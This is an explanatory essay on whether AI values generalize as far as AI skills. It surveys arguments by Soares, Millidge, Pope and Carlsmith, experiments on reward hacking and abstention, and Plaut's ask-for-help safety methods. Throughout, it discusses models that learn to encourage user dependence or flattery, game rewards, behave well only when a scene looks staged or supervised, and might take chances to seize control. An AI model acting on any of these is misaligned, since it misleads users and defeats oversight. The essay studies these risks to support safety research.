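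Soares compares good reasoning to an "attractor well". Many kinds of training push a system towards the same effective ways of thinking, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any side. Those ways of thinking work for almost any goal, so they don't determine which goal the system has, and nothing equally strong pulls the system towards the goal its developers intended.

The prediction is hard to test. Soares does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and expects that people have already seen most of the early warning signs. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind. So could systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but Soares doesn't specify those levels in advance.

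The general argument is easier to assess than the prediction. It has four main premises:

- Almost any task rewards competence.
- The world corrects mistaken beliefs.
- Nothing outside human supervision corrects mistaken values.
- Training often rewards something slightly different from the intended values.

### Almost any task rewards competence

Training environments contain bugs, wrong labels and details that their designers never considered. A model can become more capable despite many of these mistakes. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model will know less about weather than they hoped, but it will still learn something useful. A model that learns to cheat on a difficult test may also become a better planner. Similar mistakes are more harmful when developers are training a model's values, because most data contain no information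 about which values they intended.

The premise that training produces general competence is too strong if it means any training. Small transformers trained on addition often fail on numbers longer than those in their training data, and more examples of the same length may not help. General competence is more plausible in large models trained on varied data, but those data also teach a model about values. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, points out that people love to discuss values, so the training text contains plenty of material on them. Language models can already judge whether a situation is ethical, and their judgement is not obviously worse than a human's.

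If a model already has a concept of human values, alignment training may only have to direct the model towards it. Suppose it took a million bits to describe human values in full. A learner that favours simple solutions would be unlikely to arrive at them from a few thousand examples. But selecting one concept from a million that the model already knows takes only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

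Even if pretraining makes the right target simple, training may find "what raters approve of" instead, because that target may be just as easy to select and may fit the ratings better.

### Correcting beliefs and correcting values

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of the next premise in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A system can get this feedback after training as well as during it.

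Suppose most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers beginning with 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms, but also picked up a habit of writing 2 as the first digit. The base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.70, but the model writes 2.70 and uses this in a simulation of a bridge in a storm. The results are absurd, so the model checks its work, finds that 10 to the power of 2.70 is only about 500, and ignores the habit when it repeats the calculation. It doesn't need a supervisor to correct the mistake, because the mistake interferes with whatever it is trying to achieve.

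Suppose developers tried to teach the same model kindness, but their raters slightly preferred answers that made users feel they needed the assistant. As a result, the model came to value both kindness and making people dependent on it. If it acts on the second value and makes a user dependent, its plan has succeeded, so there is no error to find. It might notice that value and dislike it, but it would be judging by its current values, which the flawed training also produced, so it could just as well decide to give up the kindness.

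The contrast is less sharp in practice, partly because systems do not always correct their mistakes. The looped networks that Liang, Jin and Pan studied were poor at recovering from errors. To correct a mistake, a system also has to see its consequences, and in economics or military strategy these may be slow to appear or ambiguous. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so it may repeat the logarithm mistake in its next conversation unless the system saves the correction or trains on it.

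Developers can also correct a model's values to some extent. They penalise bad conduct in training, just as they penalise wrong predictions, and can use AI to produce more and better examples as models improve. This works as long as people keep training the model and can recognise what is wrong. Dependence is a difficult case because the raters preferred the answers that encouraged it.

A more promising reply is that some mistakes about values can become mistakes about facts. If a model's overriding goal is to help people in ways they would endorse on reflection, it can investigate whether depending on it helps them. It can read complaints from former users or ask current ones, and then treat its tendency to encourage dependence as another bad habit. Developers would not have to get every value right, but they would have to instil this one accurately enough for it to override the others.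 Training for it could go wrong in the same ways as training for kindness.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model with exactly the intended values will sometimes receive a lower score, and training will favour a model with slightly different values. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time. Ten comparisons would hardly reveal this preference, but 10,000 would show it clearly, so a reward model trained on the larger set would learn to reward flattery more reliably.

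Training on other skills might also shift a model's values. For example, during a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model that stops to consider whether the work does any good may score slightly lower than one that thinks only about the problem.

Here the reward is wrong, unlike in CoinRun, so the model can misbehave even on familiar cases, and better generalisation from the training data would not help.

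However, a flawed reward does not fully determine what a model values. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that systems trained to predict do not try to make the world easier to predict. They predict without having prediction as a goal, just as people use their eyes without making good eyesight their main goal in life.

Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiments support the general point. Describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt largely stopped learned cheating from making models misaligned in other ways. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore generalise differently, depending on what else the model reads during training. That gives developers some control, but it also means they can't infer a model's values from the reward alone.

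### Judging and doing

Millidge mainly argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. For example, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Someone who has no idea how to create a new plague can still firmly oppose creating one, so people can give an AI preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can yet do. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can reliably get it. On this view, most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to achieve it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

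Millidge also notes that a reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, added to a large language model, and that developers have rarely needed to put much effort into training it.

Judges can also simply assume that an outcome is bad when they are unsure about it. Suppose a system values a familiar plan at 6 points, give or take 1, and a strange plan at 9, give or take 5. If it subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, the familiar plan scores 5 and the strange plan scores 4, so it prefers the familiar one. An agent that is unsure how to achieve something has no such simple rule, since it may have to explore.

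These are good reasons to expect knowledge of values to generalise widely, but they have limits. The added layer can be small because it draws on everything the large model has learned, so its size is weak evidence that judging is easy. Judging a plan is also harder than checking a proof, which shows every step, because it requires predicting the plan's effects. For example, it takes an engineer to see from a blueprint that a bridge is dangerous, even though anyone can see that a collapsed bridge is bad. Finally, caution helps only if the system is unsure where its judgement is likely to be wrong, and a reward model that has learned to prefer flattery could be confident in that error.

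Experiments with reward models have also had mixed results, with some transfer from easy problems to harder ones but little gain in weak-to-strong training.

Millidge acknowledges that even a good judge can fail when a powerful system searches for plans the judge rates highly. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the judge's highest score. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while a system that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one. The stronger search is far more likely to find the judge's mistakes, even though the judge's average accuracy is the same.

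Millidge also leaves open which values developers should choose and exactly how to make an agent act on them. Models can describe the intended values without following them, like the one that listed its charter's criteria correctly but chose the cheaper crew.

### The evolution analogy

Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes passed on, including through relatives. It produced people clever enough to land on the Moon, but they do not try to maximise this number. They enjoy food and sex for their own sake, and they invented contraception.

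People also seem to correct unhelpful inherited reactions more readily than inherited desires. Adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but can hurt their performance in an exam, so students try to stay calm. Few people try to change their desire for sex when it no longer leads to children. The adrenaline reaction is like the logarithm habit, while the desire for sex is more like the model's taste for dependence.

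Pope objects that evolution is a poor comparison because it works indirectly. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns, whereas developers directly train the whole network. A closer comparison would match the genome to the code that sets up training, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Developers can also inspect a model, stop it and train it again, which evolution could not do.

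Another important difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it explicitly. Language models, however, learn about human values before most of their alignment training begins, so this training can build on an existing concept. Soares would reply that people today understand genetic fitness and still don't adopt it as their goal. That shows that understanding a goal is not enough to motivate someone to pursue it, but it doesn't show that training aimed at creating the motivation would fail.

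How badly human goals have drifted is also debatable. Most people still eat well, seek status and form families, which are the more immediate goals that evolution did instil. Yet many countries have birth rates below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. The analogy shows that a capable learner can end up with goals other than the one that shaped it, but not how likely this is for AI, because it is a single case produced by a very different process.

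### How much depends on autonomy

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how independently future systems will work. If people review each important idea and plan, they can express new preferences as new options appear, and the system's own values matter less. Soares is describing a system that goes far beyond its training without that review.

Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons by producing ideas, keeping those that worked and building on them. Each advance put them in situations their ancestors had never faced. An AI system that built on its own ideas in this way would keep moving outside its training distribution, and its values would have to generalise to each new situation. For example, a desire to keep people content does little harm in a chatbot that can only write replies, but it could be dangerous in a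 system that can invent drugs.

The speed of progress also matters. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test an alignment method on one generation before relying on it for the next. A sudden jump would remove that opportunity. AI's mathematical results in 2026 went well beyond existing knowledge, but they are a weak test of Soares's prediction because proving theorems gives a system few chances to act on bad values.

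Good behaviour in current models does not settle the question either. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible if the hardest problems appear only when systems become more capable or work with less supervision.

Alignment may not need to generalise as far as capabilities to be sufficient. Replying to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This is a lower standard than having the right values in every possible situation. An AI with odd preferences about art, for instance, might never cause serious harm. But the inputs that matter most include real opportunities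 to take control, which are among the hardest to reproduce in training.

### What experiments have measured

Most of the experimental evidence concerns the range of situations in which alignment holds, and much of it favours Soares's side. CoinRun agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, and OpenAI found that the effects of alignment midtraining faded on tests less similar to the training documents. Li, Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the form of a request without changing its meaning can weaken a model's safety behaviour while barely reducing its usefulness (*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, 2026).

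On the other side, training on the ethical-advice conversations used by Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in tests that looked quite different from those conversations. This suggests that good conduct can generalise to situations well outside the training examples when those examples are good enough.

It is less clear whether capabilities or alignment better survives further training. Later training can weaken both a model's values and its skills, but few studies measure both losses in the same model. A fair comparison would also need values and skills that were learned equally well beforehand.

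The claim that models correct their beliefs more readily than their values rests mostly on argument so far. Researchers could test it by giving one model both the logarithm habit and the taste for dependence, at about the same strength. They could then train the model on practical tasks that involve calculations and conversations, rewarding only success at the tasks. If the logarithm habit faded much faster, that would support the claim. If both faded, or neither did, the claim would look much weaker.

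### Which premises depend on the architecture

Whether a system can correct its beliefs depends partly on its design. To fix the logarithm habit, a system has to see its answer, test it and remember the result. A transformer cannot do this in a single pass, but it can if it writes out its work or runs code. A model with a fixed-size state may lose evidence it needs when the text is long. For the correction to last, the system also needs permanent memory or further training.

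Whether a task rewards competence depends more on the data than on the architecture, though the architecture limits which skills carry over to longer or more complex problems. Flawed rewards come from the supervision, so any learner that can detect the flaw could learn it.

The lack of outside correction for values would affect any learner, whatever its architecture. Training data can fail to settle both a system's beliefs and its values. Once the system is in use, its experience keeps producing new evidence about whether its beliefs are true, but evidence about which values its developers intended has to come from people, either directly or through what they have written.

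Whether the goal is a free parameter, as Soares suggests, may depend on the architecture. Some planning systems have a separate component that scores outcomes, so developers can replace the goal and leave the skills intact. Millidge calls it trivial to make such a planner pursue a specific goal. In a language model, goals and skills share the same weights, and training on human text may make some goals much more likely than others. The goal would then not be completely free, but Soares's conclusion could still hold if the most likely goals were close to the intended one without matching it.

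## Safety methods that reduce reliance on generalisation

If good behaviour doesn't generalise as far as skills do, developers can try to rely less on generalisation. They can train on more of the situations that matter, or build systems that notice an unfamiliar situation and then stop, ask for help or leave the decision to a person.

### Broadening the training set

In January 2026 an alignment researcher proposed that alignment training include the decisions that worry people most, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, and how a model should reason about its own goals. Developers would generate many versions of each decision, including some designed to tempt the model, and train it to respond well.

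The researcher compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If all the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is new but inside the range, and one with six is just outside it. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is new in several ways at once. Training a chatbot and hoping it would run the world well is closer to this last case. Developers can fill gaps inside the range, and extend it where mistakes would be serious. For example, a model trained to be helpful and harmless might one day infer that humans are a tiny share of the beings it could help. Developers who care what it would conclude from that should include such cases in its training.

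The added examples should vary both in details that should affect the model's answer, such as the kind of decision, and in details that should not, such as the setting, the wording and the length of the task. Varying details that should not matter has worked in robotics, where random changes to wall colours, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped networks perform in the real world. Varying details that should matter can rule out unwanted lessons. If every example of honesty involves a lie that someone could detect, the examples fit "be honest when a lie could be detected" as well as "be honest".

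The CoinRun experiments support widening the training distribution, since moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely corrected the agent's goal. But in CoinRun it was obvious what to vary. Situations described in text can differ in a great many ways, and nobody has a list of them. Widening the range by 10% along each of 100 independent dimensions makes the space to cover nearly 14,000 times larger, so developers have to guess which differences matter.

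### Situations that developers cannot stage

Some of the most important situations may be impossible to include in training or testing. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". To find out for certain whether a system would refuse a real opportunity to take control, developers would have to give it one, and if it accepted, they might not get another chance to correct it.

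Other situations would be safe to test but are impossible or impractical to create. Developers cannot fake a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, because the model could check any claimed factors by multiplying them. Tasks that take months are too slow to repeat often. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking or manipulation could be dangerous even in an ordinary test.

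Developers can describe such situations in documents, as in midtraining, or simulate them, but a model may recognise a simulation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes one way this could undermine training. If a model behaves like a mixture of policies, each for different conditions, training may change which policy it expresses without changing the policies themselves. The model could then learn to behave well whenever a scene looks staged and keep another policy for scenes that look real. The paper's demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

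Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since people can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the opportunity. Developers can also test a system on a huge number of safe inputs and study how its behaviour changes between very different safe settings.

### Plaut's case for caution

In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut accepts that training will never cover everything and asks what a system should do when it meets something new. Plaut reasons that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is a difference between training and use. One of Plaut's examples is a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Deception can also fit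 this description, when a system behaves well under supervision and misbehaves once supervision ends.

Plaut grants several exceptions. A fault may have occurred in training, but too rarely for anyone to find it, or developers may have found it and judged it acceptable. Flawed rewards can also teach a model bad behaviour, such as flattery. Agents that are each safe on their own can cause harm together, and most privacy problems have little to do with unfamiliar situations.

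Better generalisation alone cannot solve the problem, because the training data may not contain the answer. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a clear counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A human supervisor could tell it, but people can't watch every action of every system, and an AI supervisor might generalise badly too. Plaut therefore wants systems to request supervision when they are uncertain, and to do nothing or follow a safe fallback until they receive it.

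A misaligned system might not ask. Plaut agrees, and does not intend the method to catch systems that are already misaligned. The method would be part of alignment training, which would produce a system that has a reason to ask because it is uncertain about its objective.

### A guarantee for learning when to ask

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trial and error, which fails when errors are permanent. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to none, an agent cannot learn on its own which is which before it chooses. A mentor can tell it, but the agent still has to know when to ask.

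Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor only a small number of questions. If the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero over longer and longer periods, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is no help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and over a million steps the agent asks about only 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the rest, and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if the average mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one over the whole million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

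Stronger assumptions make a guarantee possible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that starts with no knowledge, can make irreversible errors and never gets to start again. They assume that:

- A mentor is always available to demonstrate an action. The mentor can be imperfect, because the theorem compares the agent with the mentor and not with an ideal agent.
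- Advice carries over to similar situations. The possible harm from reusing it grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent observes its whole situation and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for a similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it usually takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

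Over *T* steps, the number of questions the agent asks grows no faster than *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The total reward the agent loses relative to the mentor has almost the same bound. Because this exponent is less than 1, the agent asks less and less often, and its average loss per step approaches zero.

The bound on the rate of questions can fall extremely slowly, however. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, but they suggest that giving the agent some training data at the start could improve the bounds considerably.

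### Whether language models abstain when they should

Language models can be cautious by declining to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions, more than 35,000 of which had no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

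Newer models have similar trouble. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models that plan actions for robots abstained in only 9% to 39% of cases. They were better at noticing that an object was missing than at noticing that an instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning made models in the GPT 5.4 family abstain less often.

A model that abstains often may still abstain at the wrong times. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. One reason may be that the questions came from specialised studies of the Arctic, and a model that doesn't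 know a study's finding has good reason to abstain in both versions.

Models also respond too weakly to the penalty for an error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that four frontier models abstained more often as the confidence required for an answer rose. At required levels of 75% and 90%, however, they would still have scored better by never answering.

Training models to abstain can make them decline more unanswerable questions, but it often makes them attempt fewer answerable ones too. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found both effects in its tests of models fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning moved these models along the existing trade-off without improving it.

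Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information. They checked separately whether the written reasoning mentioned that information was missing and whether the model then abstained. They also trained the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it.

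| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, after training | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen, original | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen, after training | 72.9% | 72.4% |

After training, both models almost always abstained when they noticed a gap, but Qwen still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about five points for DeepSeek and four for Qwen. The training questions were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine, so some of the improvement probably carried over to new subjects. By contrast, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained with other methods to abstain in one domain struggle to do so in others.

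Simply telling agents to quit if they cannot rule out harm may make them safer. Plaut describes a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, in which this instruction raised the models' average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The test did not compare the instruction with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

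### The detector has to generalise too

All these methods need a way to recognise unfamiliar cases. In practice this is usually a trained network, which has to work on cases unlike its training data. Any network added to check it would have the same problem.

Plaut and colleagues reply that recognising an unfamiliar situation is easier than fully understanding it. The coffee robot only has to detect that it has never had to work around a vase, not work out what the vase is worth. A false alarm also leads to little more than an unnecessary question, so developers can make the detector very sensitive.

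An imperfect detector is still useful if it fails in different cases from the agent. Suppose the agent acts badly in 10% of unfamiliar situations, and the detector fails to recognise 10% of unfamiliar situations. If the failures are independent, the agent acts badly without asking in only 1% of unfamiliar situations. If both fail in the same situations, the figure is still 10%. A detector that relies on the agent's own understanding may be closer to the second case.

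Some evidence from language models supports the reply. The original models that Gu and colleagues tested detected missing information more than twice as often as they abstained. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to report this. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, and did so better in more capable models. But these tests used exam-style questions and problems with missing information, so they are weak evidence that a model would recognise a new kind of opportunity to cause harm.

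It is also hard to define what counts as unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. Spots of these sizes normally carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped between those two widths, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the spots as very different. The detector therefore depends on some knowledge of which differences matter, which the agent may lack. Asking for help reduces the step that Gao wants developers to justify, but does not remove it.

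*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested an agent in the video game CoinRun that had been trained with the coin at the far right. The agent could ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its score even when it rarely asked, but it asked most often after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already run past the coin. It apparently became unsure when it reached a wall with no coin, and much less so when it passed a coin in the middle of the level.

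In a follow-up that Plaut describes, a pair of more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer a level took. This worked because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, which would test whether a detector can recognise the problem in time.
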